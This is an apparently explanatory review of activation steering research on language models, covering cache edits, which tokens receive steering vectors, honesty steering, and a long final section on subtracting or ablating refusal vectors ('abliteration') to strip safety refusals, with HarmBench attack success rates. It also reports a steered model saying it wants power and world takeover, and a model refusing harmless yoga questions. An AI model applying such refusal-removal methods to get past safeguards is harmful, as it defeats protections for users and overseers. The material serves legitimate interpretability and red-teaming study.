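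The formula for the cache route helps explain these results. The term Wv is the same for every prompt because it depends only on the vector and the head. Cheng and colleagues call it the steering value vector, and their version includes the normalisation that the simple formula leaves out. They translated each of these vectors into the words it made most likely, and many were about refusal or harm. One head in Gemma produced words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". Steering value vectors sometimes translated into recognisable words even when the steering vector itself did not.

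Full-sequence steering probably makes attention weights look less important than they would under another schedule. When every token carries the same vector, p is always 1, so a head that shifts its attention from one token to another still picks up the same amount of the vector. Under prompt-only steering, the same shift would change p, and with it the amount that reaches the answer. Cheng and colleagues didn't test prompt-only steering, so we can't assume the loss of 8.83 points applies to it.

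Their experiments also don't isolate the cache. A token attends to itself as well as to earlier tokens, so freezing the values blocks part of the vector's effect through the current token too. Some of the effect passes through the multilayer perceptrons. On the harmful requests in Llama, removing the vector's direct effect on them weakened steering more than freezing all the values did, but on the harmless requests it weakened steering less. Attention's share of the effect therefore varies with the model and the kind of request.

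Cheng and colleagues kept most of the steering vector's effect after setting about 85% of its entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. One attention head in Gemma counteracted the others by removing harm-related content. The researchers studied only refusal, at one layer per model, and examined the perceptrons less closely than attention.

### A single edit to the cache

Later tokens read stored keys and values, so an experimenter can edit these directly instead of the residual stream. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) did this to make small models write out their reasoning. They collected pairs of prompts with the same example questions, one with worked solutions and the other with only the answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences between the paired prompts,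 which gave one vector for keys and one for values at every layer.

To steer a new answer, they let the model process the prompt, added these vectors to the stored keys and values of a single prompt token at every layer, and generated the answer without intervening again. By the time the last prompt token is in the cache, the model has already computed the probabilities for the first word of the answer. They therefore appended a neutral token, such as a line break, so the model would read the edited entry before writing that word.

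Belitsky and colleagues distinguish between the vertical spread of an added vector's effect through the remaining layers and its horizontal spread to later tokens. Adding the vector at every token can compound the effect until the text deteriorates. A finished token's cached keys and values don't pass through any more layers, so an edit to them can spread only horizontally at first. This allowed Belitsky and colleagues to edit every layer at once. The edit can still affect later tokens' activations and their own cached keys and values, because the model uses the edited keys and values when it processes those tokens.

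Editing one token can affect a whole answer, but it does not reliably improve accuracy, and the gains were mostly small. The experiment covered six models and four sets of reasoning questions, which gives 24 combinations. When the model always chose its most likely next token, the edit improved accuracy in 20 combinations, and the average gain across all 24 was 1.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on science questions, where Llama 3.2 3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On grade-school mathematics, the average change was close to zero. When the models sampled tokens at random, as chat systems often do, accuracy improved in only 14 of the 24 combinations.

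Editing the cached values alone can also be enough. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports an experiment that added the difference between good and bad examples to the values and left the keys unchanged. In the two models tested, editing only the middle third of the layers had the same effect as editing them all. The values-only result is consistent with the finding that refusal steering works mainly through values, although neither cache experiment involved refusal.

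### Why edited entries mattered little in another experiment

Vitenko got a very different result with a model that reasons at length before it answers. To reduce unnecessary checking, which often starts with a word such as "Wait", Vitenko added a fixed vector to Qwen3-1.7B only at paragraph breaks in its reasoning, about 36 times per answer. On 1,319 grade-school math questions, a version that did not steer the first 255 generated tokens shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

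The effect didn't fade during long answers. In a separate test of 120 questions, 46.8% of the 31st to 50th paragraphs began with an expression of doubt without steering, and none did with steering. When a random vector of equal length was added in the same places, 43.1% did.

Vitenko checked whether this meant the additions were accumulating in the cache and found little sign of it. The check used 789 steered answers to hard questions, about 1.93 million tokens. Vitenko ran each answer through the model twice with exactly the same text, once with the vector at the paragraph breaks and once without it, and compared the probability of every token. For the roughly 1% of tokens that came straight after a steered break, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. The additions could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1%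 of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

Steering still worked at the 50th paragraph because the vector was added again at every paragraph break. Each addition changed how the next paragraph began, and that opening shaped the rest of the paragraph. The cache contributed little to the lasting effect.

The cache effect may still have mattered. The answers averaged about 2,450 tokens, so the remaining 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer whose probability changed by more than a fifth. If a different token had been chosen at one of those points, the text after it could have changed too. Vitenko's test couldn't detect this because it held the text fixed. Many tokens in a mathematical solution are also nearly certain, and a token with a probability of 0.99 can't become much more likely, so its ratio will tend to be close to 1.

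Belitsky and colleagues edited fewer tokens than Vitenko but saw an effect on whole answers, so the number of edited tokens doesn't explain that effect. But they changed the keys and values at every layer, using vectors that were themselves taken from keys and values. Vitenko added one vector to the residual stream after layer 20 of 28, so the stored keys and values could change in only eight layers. Vitenko's vector was meant to change the start of the next paragraph, whereas theirs were meant to change the style of everything that followed.

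The position of the edits also differed. Belitsky and colleagues edited a token right before the answer, when the model had not yet generated any of its wording. Vitenko made edits in the middle of long solutions, where the existing text already strongly influenced what came next.

The two studies also measured different things. Belitsky and colleagues let the model write freely and scored its final answer, so their result includes any effect carried by the generated text. If the edited cache only made the model more likely to open with "First", that word alone could lead to a step-by-step solution. Vitenko excluded such effects by comparing identical texts. The results are therefore compatible. Nobody has yet run Vitenko's comparison on the answers of Belitsky and colleagues, which would show how much of their effect stayed in the cache.

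Refusal probably depends heavily on the text route, because it is usually clear early in a reply whether the model will comply. Cheng and colleagues got much better results when they trained their refusal vectors on the first 64 tokens of each reply than on all 512, and they suggest this is because refusal typically appears early. A vector that changes only those early tokens could therefore determine the rest of the reply, even if its traces in the cache had almost no effect by the second paragraph.

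## What does the choice of tokens change in practice?

Bao and colleagues compared token positions by training a separate vector for each choice. They tested harmless concepts from AxBench on three chat models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B). Steering four prompt tokens gave better overall answers than steering the whole conversation, and it damaged the models' arithmetic much less. But four-token steering was less effective when the user asked the model to avoid the concept, and on the two smaller models it was also weaker in long prompts.

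### Four tokens against the whole conversation

For each model, Bao and colleagues took ten concepts with 72 training examples each. They trained the vector and its strength together, tried a range of training settings, and recorded the best overall AxBench score (out of 2) for each choice of positions:

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and answer token | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
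| Every prompt token | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First two prompt tokens | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Last two prompt tokens | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First four and last four prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Steering every prompt token brought out the concept most strongly. Its best concept ratings were 1.12, 1.41 and 1.58, compared with 0.97, 1.17 and 1.27 for full-sequence steering. But its overall scores were the lowest or joint lowest in the table, because the answers got worse in other ways. Both the best and the worst results in the table come from prompt-only steering, so readers can't predict the results from that label alone.

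The position of the steered tokens mattered more than their number. Steering four tokens split between the two ends of the prompt worked better than steering four at the beginning or four at the end on all three models, and doubling the number to eight brought no gain. Some of the differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, too small to rank the options with only ten concepts. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up between a fifth and a third of a typical prompt.

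All four of these tokens come from Gemma's chat format rather than the user's question. The first two mark the start of the text and the start of the user's turn. The last two are the label for the model's turn and the line break after it.

Bao and colleagues then tested more concepts, 500 for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. With the preference objective, four-token steering scored 0.803 and 0.905 on the Gemma models and 1.102 on Qwen, compared with 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982 for full-sequence steering. Most of the improvement came from answers that followed the question better, while fluency hardly changed. Simple prompting still did best on Gemma-2-9B, but on Qwen it scored 1.060, slightly below four-token steering.

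Four-token steering also needs less computation than full-sequence steering, but the saving is negligible. For a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, full-sequence steering makes 148 additions and four-token steering makes 4. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, each addition takes about one three-millionth of the computation for a token. Prompting takes more computation on short questions, because the model must process about 100 extra tokens of instructions. With a 16,000-token prompt, Bao and colleagues estimate that those instructions add less than 1% to the computation for prefill.

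### Arithmetic under steering

To find out what steering does to a model's other abilities, Bao and colleagues gave the steered models a small set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The vectors were still pushing unrelated concepts, such as programming constructs. These are the average accuracies over 50 concepts, using vectors trained with the next-token objective:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
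|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Full-sequence steering | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Full-sequence steering at half strength | 33.6% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| Four-token steering | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |

With the preference-trained vectors included, full-sequence steering at full strength lowered arithmetic accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, and four-token steering lowered it by 18 to 29. The losses on multiple-choice knowledge questions were smaller, at 13 to 35 points for full-sequence steering and 1 to 19 for four-token steering. Arithmetic accuracy probably fell more because a solution depends on many correct tokens in a row, all of which full-sequence steering disturbs, while a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter.

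Some of the lost accuracy reflects how the answers were scored rather than a failure to reason. Asked for the total cost of a food delivery, Qwen, steered towards programming with the four-token method, wrote a short program that would have computed the correct total but never stated the number. Bao and colleagues counted this as wrong because the model had not done the arithmetic itself.

The half-strength results show that the damage depends on steering strength as well as position. On the two larger models, full-sequence steering at half strength preserved more arithmetic ability than four-token steering at full strength. With the preference-trained vectors, it preserved less, with 59.1% against 66.8% on Gemma-2-9B and 77.6% against 79.2% on Qwen. Which position does less damage can therefore depend on the strengths being compared.

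Bao and colleagues also looked at attention in Gemma-2-2B, using one request for a cake recipe and one vector for dates and publication details. Under full-sequence steering, three of the eight heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the words of the question and attended mainly to the marker at the start of the sequence. Four-token steering left the attention patterns close to normal. This could explain why full-sequence answers followed the question less well, but it is only one example. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering hardly depends on changes to attention weights, so these changes may damage the answer more than they steer it.

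### Contrary instructions and long prompts

Full-sequence steering was better than four-token steering at overriding instructions that opposed it. Bao and colleagues had another language model rewrite each test question so that it told the steered model to avoid the concept. For the concept of nighttime, one rewritten question asked for places to visit in November without any references to the night. With the next-token vectors, full-sequence steering scored 0.59, 0.79 and 0.91 on the three models, while four-token steering scored 0.43, 0.58 and 0.71. Prompting scored at most 0.13, since it gave the model two contradictory written instructions.

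Halving the strength of full-sequence steering lowered its scores to between 0.10 and 0.15, about the same as prompting. Half strength preserved most of the larger models' arithmetic ability but made the vector almost useless against contrary instructions. Four-token steering was a better compromise, although full-sequence steering at full strength was harder to override. Full-sequence steering would give a red-teamer a more demanding test of whether a vector can overcome written instructions, but the model's answers would be worse.

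Long prompts were a problem for four-token steering on the smaller models. The arithmetic prompts contained five worked examples and ran to about 1,000 tokens, so Bao and colleagues also rated how well the concept appeared in those answers. With the next-token vectors, the concept ratings were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence steering | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
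| Four-token steering | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

If attention were uniform, four tokens would get 20% of it in a 20-token prompt and 0.4% in a 1,000-token prompt. That would explain the weak results on the Gemma models but not the strong one on Qwen. Four-token steering kept answers on topic better than full-sequence steering on all three models, with ratings for following the question of 1.91 to 1.97, compared with 1.09 to 1.32. This gave it a higher overall score on Qwen (1.04 against 0.75), but full-sequence steering still scored higher on the Gemma models.

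Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's size and capability. That may be right, but Qwen also had a different developer and different training, and three models aren't enough to separate these causes. A thousand tokens is also short compared with the documents and conversations people now give to chat models.

### Why one vector can't simply replace another

Bao and colleagues argue that a vector trained for the full sequence doesn't work on just four prompt tokens without further adjustment, because training finds different vectors for the two cases. The cosine similarity between a full-sequence vector and a four-token vector for the same concept was below 0.25. Vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives were much more similar, with cosine similarities above 0.5.

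A full-sequence vector can push each new word towards the concept as the model writes it, while a four-token vector directly affects only the first word. Any influence the four-token vector has on the answer a hundred tokens later comes through the changes it made to the cache. Before multiplication by the strength, the four-token vectors had lengths of 10 to 40, while the full-sequence vectors were mostly shorter than 10.

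A vector may still work in the other position even when the angle is large. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared also pointed in quite different directions, but they worked through largely the same connections. A tester who moves a vector to other tokens must at least search for a new strength.

Editing the cache directly isn't an easy substitute either. When Bao and colleagues applied the cache-editing method of Belitsky and colleagues to Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 0.180 on ten concepts, compared with 0.919 for a full-sequence vector. Bao and colleagues used a strength that had worked for other models without tuning it, so the method might do better with tuning. The method also uses averaged differences rather than a trained vector, which is a disadvantage on AxBench wherever the vector is applied.

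### How much strength each position can take

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measured how the usable range of strengths depends on position. (This is a different paper from the study of answer letters by Gao, Peng and colleagues.) They used difference-of-means vectors for harmless concepts from AxBench on two older models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each position they looked for the lowest strength at which most cases began to produce broken text:

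| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and answer token | 3 | 3 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every answer token | 50 | 80 |

These numbers are the strengths at which the text breaks down, so they aren't safe settings. The answers were also no longer than 32 tokens, and longer ones might have broken down at lower strengths. Still, the numbers show why a comparison at a single strength can mislead. At a strength of 5, steering the whole prompt is already breaking the text, while steering the last prompt token is at most a tenth of the way to its breakdown point.

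The two settings with lower strength limits both add the vector to the question itself. The number of steered tokens doesn't explain the difference, because steering every answer token involves up to 32 additions yet tolerated as much strength as a single addition at the end of the prompt. Because of normalisation, a large addition shrinks the activation's original content. If this happens at every prompt token, later tokens have no undamaged copy of the question to attend to. This would also fit the low overall scores for steering every prompt token in the experiments of Bao and colleagues, though neither experiment tested the explanation.

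Gao and colleagues also claim that nobody can reliably predict what a given vector will do to a given prompt. For each prompt, they define the ideal change as the difference between the model's activation when it expresses the concept and when it doesn't. A steering vector averaged over many prompts never matches this change exactly. The part of the vector that points in a different direction can help or hinder the concept's appearance, depending on which other concepts that part contains.

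They argue that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same change. Suppose activations had two entries and the model represented three concepts as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A change of (1, 1) could be the third concept alone or equal amounts of the first two. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which mixture produced it, and the effect of the mismatched part depends on the mixture.

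In the experiments, two prompts with similar ideal changes were no more likely than others to respond at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034). This supports the claim that the ideal change doesn't determine the outcome. The outcome might still be predictable by other means, such as first trying the vector on the same prompt at a low strength. The trend across many prompts is still measurable, so a success rate over a large set of prompts is more informative than a result on one.

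### When the first token does most of the work

A vector applied at every token can still have most of its effect at one. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained single-layer vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. A vector at the last layer can only change the next token's probabilities, but in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one.

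Across 1,000 prompts, the largest changes came at the first token of the answer, where the vector made the word "To" more likely. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting the answer in a way that led the model into a worked solution.

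A constant vector can have such an uneven effect because the change in a word's probability depends on how likely the word already was. Suppose the vector adds 2 to a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A word with a probability of 20% rises to about 65%, but one with a probability of 0.1% rises only to about 0.7%. "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution but rarely fits in the middle of one, so adding the same amount to its score changes the opening much more than the rest.

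The effect was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, where the favoured opening was "Step". When the model always chose its most likely next token, adding that word to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector kept disturbing tokens after the opening. One layer earlier, the vector for the Qwen model changed the opening and also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" partway through an answer, which may have kept the model from finishing too soon.

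Anyone comparing steering schedules for refusal could run the same check, to see how much the additions to later tokens contribute.

### Correcting only the tokens that need it

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters chose the token positions in advance. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instead used the model's activations to choose them. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to hide their own mistakes from users or to be dismissive of people in distress, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

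To decide which tokens to correct, they measured how far each activation extends along the steering direction. Call this number ρ. A simple classifier, trained on good and bad answers to 50 scenarios, supplied a threshold m that separates the two kinds. With u as the steering direction scaled to length 1, they tested two rules for tokens with ρ below m:

h ← h + (s − ρ)u

h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)u

The first rule moves the activation to a fixed target s, chosen from the range typical of good answers. The second reflects it across the threshold when α is 1, so a token far on the wrong side gets a large correction and a token just below the threshold gets a tiny one. Both rules leave every other token alone. With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, they compare with ordinary steering as follows:

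| ρ before steering | Adding 4 to every token | Moving to the target | Reflecting across the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary steering leaves the first token on the wrong side. It also pushes the third token, which needed no steering, possibly beyond the range of good answers.

All three methods restored much of the missing behaviour in Llama's single answers. Another language model rated the answers at about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, 71 to 78 for compassion and 87 to 95 for coherence. The methods differed more in their side effects. Uniform addition lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at the settings Herbster and colleagues selected as best, while the reflecting rule preserved ability best.

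The target rule did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, many tokens in ordinary questions fell below or close to the threshold, although they had nothing to do with honesty, and the rule moved them all the way to the target. The reflecting rule changed tokens near the threshold only slightly. A rule that corrects only "bad" tokens therefore depends on where the threshold is, and a classifier trained on one kind of conversation may put it in the wrong place for another.

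Each method can steer all tokens, including the prompt, or only the generated tokens. Herbster and colleagues chose between these options together with the layer and strength, looking for the strongest effect that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. Their main results therefore compare the methods at their best settings and don't show how much coherence a tester would gain or lose by steering only the generated tokens.

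### Several turns of conversation

Herbster and colleagues point out that nearly all steering experiments use a single question and answer. To test longer conversations, they had a second, unsteered copy of the model play the user. In 20 conversations of five turns each, this user asked about a different part of a concealed mistake each time. In another 40, of ten turns each, it played someone looking for emotional support.

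All three methods kept restoring honesty and compassion to the end of the conversations. Coherence also stayed steady in the honesty conversations. In the longer compassion conversations, it declined under uniform addition but stayed steady under the two selective rules. Uniform addition also made the model repeat itself most, both in whole sentences and in four-word phrases from earlier turns. The reflecting rule caused the least repetition. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with this rule repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

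A coherence score for a single answer wouldn't reveal this problem, because a fluent answer can still repeat what the model said two turns earlier. The repetition also fits the incoherence that Kang and colleagues saw when they edited every token.

Herbster and colleagues also steered players in a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the reflecting rule. Steering can thus remain effective through a long interaction, even when the model's role requires lying. But the win rate doesn't show whether the impostors became honest or just played badly.

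Steering was available at every turn of these conversations, so they can't show what effect remains after it stops. Testing this would require steering one answer, switching the vector off, and comparing the next turns with and without the old cache. Four-token steering has a similar gap, because the long prompts that Bao and colleagues used contained worked examples rather than earlier turns. In a real conversation, the tester would also have to decide whether to steer the template tokens once at the start or again at every turn. The results for honesty and compassion may not hold for refusals, which Herbster and colleagues list among the behaviours they have yet to test.

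## What happened when researchers subtracted a refusal vector?

The reply about loving cereal comes from an experiment that Nina Panickssery published in August 2023. She built a refusal vector for Llama 2 7B Chat and subtracted it while the model generated its answers.

### The first test on Llama 2

Panickssery wrote a few pairs of responses by hand, each containing a refusal and an answer to the same question. She had two other chat models, Claude 2 and GPT-4, generate the rest. Many of the questions were about minor cheating or matters of opinion. Both models also wrote the answers that a chat model is supposed to refuse to give, though this sometimes took careful prompting. She then turned the pairs into two-option questions, as in contrastive activation addition.

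She tried the vector at a range of layers and strengths, on questions that Llama 2 normally declines or answers with a disclaimer. When asked about the Democratic Party, the unsteered model said it had no personal opinions, while the steered model claimed to have many, then gave a bland summary of the party's aims. The steered model also predicted that Apple's stock would keep growing, and said it felt sadness and was conscious. When the vector was applied at some layers, the model described stereotypes, which it usually refuses to do.

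Subtracting the vector didn't always remove the disclaimers. The steered model still introduced its political opinions with "I'm just an AI", which it normally says to explain why it has no opinions. Its answer about favourite pastimes kept returning to the joy of a well-crafted sentence, so the subtraction may have affected its writing as well as its refusals.

Panickssery also took the dot product of the refusal vector and the model's activations as it wrote. A dot product is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. It was positive for phrases such as "I apologize" and negative for phrases such as "examples of". The vector therefore tracks the language of refusal, but we can't use these values to separate the decision to refuse from the polite wording that usually comes with it.

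Panickssery reported example outputs but no rates. She chose the settings after seeing their effects and did not report a control with a random vector, so her examples show what the steered model could write but not how often it would do so.

### When a steered model says that it wants power

When asked whether it wanted more power, the steered model said yes and explained that this fitted its purpose. It also said it wanted to take over the world. Without steering, it denied both.

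These answers are weak evidence that the model secretly wants power. Panickssery built the vector from examples of responding and declining, so subtracting it pushes the model to respond, whatever the question. The steered model also answered yes to questions about sadness, consciousness and eating cereal. Its answer about cereal is false, since a language model can't eat, and the same push produced its answer about power.

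Subtracting the refusal vector makes Llama 2 less likely to answer "no" as well as less likely to refuse, because its usual denials and refusals open with the same words, along the lines of "As a responsible and ethical AI language model". The model could still have said no, but with this opening less likely, "yes" was an easy way to continue.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steered model would say yes 90% of the time if it had a hidden wish for power and 80% of the time if it didn't. A tester who initially thought there was a 1% chance of such a wish should raise that to about 1.1% after a yes.

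The answers can still be leads for further tests. Panickssery suggested, more speculatively, that the method might reveal hidden goals such as avoiding being switched off. If training had taught a model to deny a goal it really had, subtracting a refusal vector might get past the denial, and a tester who dismissed every such answer would miss the goal. If the model says it wants more power, the tester could ask whether it also wants less. A yes to both questions would suggest a general push towards agreement. The tester could also repeat the questions with a random vector, or give the model tasks in which a wish for power would affect its choices.

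### Adding bias while subtracting refusal

Lu and Rimsky (2024) ran a similar check in their study of social bias, *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*. (Rimsky is the same person as Panickssery.) Lu and Rimsky used the same Llama 2 model and built steering vectors for gender, racial and religious bias from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text. They tested the model on unfinished sentences about people from different groups. Without steering, it completed the gender sentences with some bias and refused the ones about race and religion.

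Adding a bias vector alone did not produce the biased answers the researchers expected. The model refused and called the prompt offensive, even when they made the vector much stronger. When they added the bias vector and subtracted a refusal vector at the same time, rescaling the activations to their original length, the model gave clearly more biased answers. Its output sometimes still included a statement that it couldn't respond, followed by a response.

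They then subtracted the refusal vector alone. The model gave generic completions, such as people working as doctors, lawyers or engineers, and was no more biased than before. So subtracting the refusal vector let the model answer, and the bias came from the bias vector. Panickssery made no comparison that separated these two effects for the questions about power.

A tester who had added only the bias vector might have concluded that the model resisted bias, when refusal was hiding the vector's effect. But the biased answers don't show that the model would produce them on its own, because the experimenters had added the bias. The racial vector also produced gender and religious bias. Lu and Rimsky suggest that it was the most effective of the three because it came from the most examples (300, compared with 72 for gender and 78 for religion). Like the 2023 experiment, the study gives sample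 answers from one model and no success rates.

### Thirteen models in 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported refusal rates for 13 open chat models. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

For each model, they took the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at the chat-template tokens, the same contrast that Cheng and colleagues used later. This gave a candidate vector for every layer and template token. To choose one, they used further requests to test whether removing the vector stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and whether it otherwise had little effect on harmless prompts. None of these requests appeared in the final tests.

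Arditi and colleagues compared subtracting the vector with a related operation called directional ablation, which removes whatever part of an activation lies along the vector:

h ← h − (u·h)u

Here u is the refusal vector scaled to length 1. Suppose u is (1, 0), harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 2), and harmless ones have an average of (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0). Subtracting it moves the harmful average to (1, 2), where the harmless average was. But it also moves the harmless average to (−3, 2), which may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Ablation moves both averages to (0, 2).

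Subtraction and ablation stopped refusals about equally well on 100 harmful requests. The share of Llama 3 8B's answers containing a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1% with either. The share that LlamaGuard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 16% with subtraction and 15% with ablation. Subtraction did more damage to ordinary text, as the example would suggest. Llama 3 8B's average prediction error on its own answers to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with subtraction, but only to 0.213 with ablation. Subtraction raised this error more than ablation did in all 13 models.

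Adding the vector instead made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This is hard to explain as general damage to the model, which wouldn't be expected to produce polite refusals. A single direction could therefore both suppress and induce refusal, although refusal may involve other directions too.

Anyone who has a model's weights can make the ablation permanent. Arditi and colleagues did this to compare it with other attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own trained grader. The attack success rates were:

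| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's just calls it a helpful assistant. The two smaller Qwen models still had attack success rates of 75.5% and 78.0% when given Llama 2's prompt, so the wording doesn't explain the gap between the families. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. An attack success rate for a model like Llama 2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the system prompt.

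The edited models kept most of their other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on grade-school mathematics. Qwen 7B was an exception in mathematics, where its score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. One question was why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for a cover-up. The edit gave the model no new evidence of aliens, so this is another case in which removing refusal made a model go along with a question. This doesn't always happen. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

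### Rates on newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers have found the same basic result on some newer ones. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues reached success rates of 80–85% on three small models by subtracting a difference-of-means vector. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports a success rate of 96.9% on HarmBench for the best vector trained on one example, so a typical one would probably do worse.

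Newer models may still be harder to change. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from several developers. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for permanently editing refusal out of a model's weights.) Young tested five pairs of models on 972 harmful requests and used WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, as the grader. These are the shares of requests that each model refused before and after an edit based on the difference of means:

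| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 76.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 89.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B (2025) | 83.2% | 33.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (2025) | 84.1% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (2024) | 55.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (2025) | 73.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 72.1% | 20.6% |
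| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 88.5% | 54.6% |

The newer model refused more after the edit in four of the five pairs, but this doesn't show that its refusals were harder to remove in general. The difference-of-means edit seemed to have no effect on Gemma-4-31B, yet the model refused only 0.6% of the requests after an edit that Young fitted by optimisation. Qwen3.8-27B still refused 40.4% after the optimised edit, but only 14.0% after a variant of the difference-of-means edit. A tester who tried only one method could easily reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

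Chance also had a large effect. Young repeated the search for an edit on the two smallest models and found that the remaining refusal rate typically varied by about 9 percentage points from run to run. The larger models had only one run per method. When Young averaged the methods based on refusal directions and allowed for this variation, OLMo was the only one of the four larger pairs whose newer model clearly kept more refusals. Young concludes that resistance depends on the pair, the method and the search budget, not on a model's age alone.

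The rates aren't directly comparable with those for live steering. Young accepted only edits that had little effect on how the model began its answers to harmless prompts, and a less cautious attacker might remove more refusals. Four of the eight larger models also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so part of the refusal direction can remain after an edit to the weights. Subtracting a vector from the residual stream avoids this, so live steering might work better on those models.

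The results also depend on which requests are tested. Young tried three direction-based methods on the Gemma pair, including the difference-of-means edit. Averaged over the three methods, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points lower on four public sets of harmful requests. A single overall rate hides this difference, and changing the share of coding requests in the test set could change which model refuses more often overall.

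### What counts as a successful attack?

An attack success rate also depends on the grader. The simplest grader searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts an answer without them as a success. By that measure, subtracting the refusal vector from Llama 3 8B succeeded on 99% of the requests. LlamaGuard 2 classified only 84% of the answers as unsafe.

Arditi and colleagues give examples where the two graders' results differ. The flat-Earth answer contained no refusal phrase but wasn't harmful. One edited model, asked for bomb instructions, described something closer to a bath bomb. The phrase search can also miss a successful attack, as when another model began by refusing and then helped anyway.

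Phrase matching is especially unreliable with steering, because a strong vector can make the model produce gibberish, which counts as a success because it contains no apology. A random-vector control helps reveal this problem, but someone still has to check whether the answers make sense.

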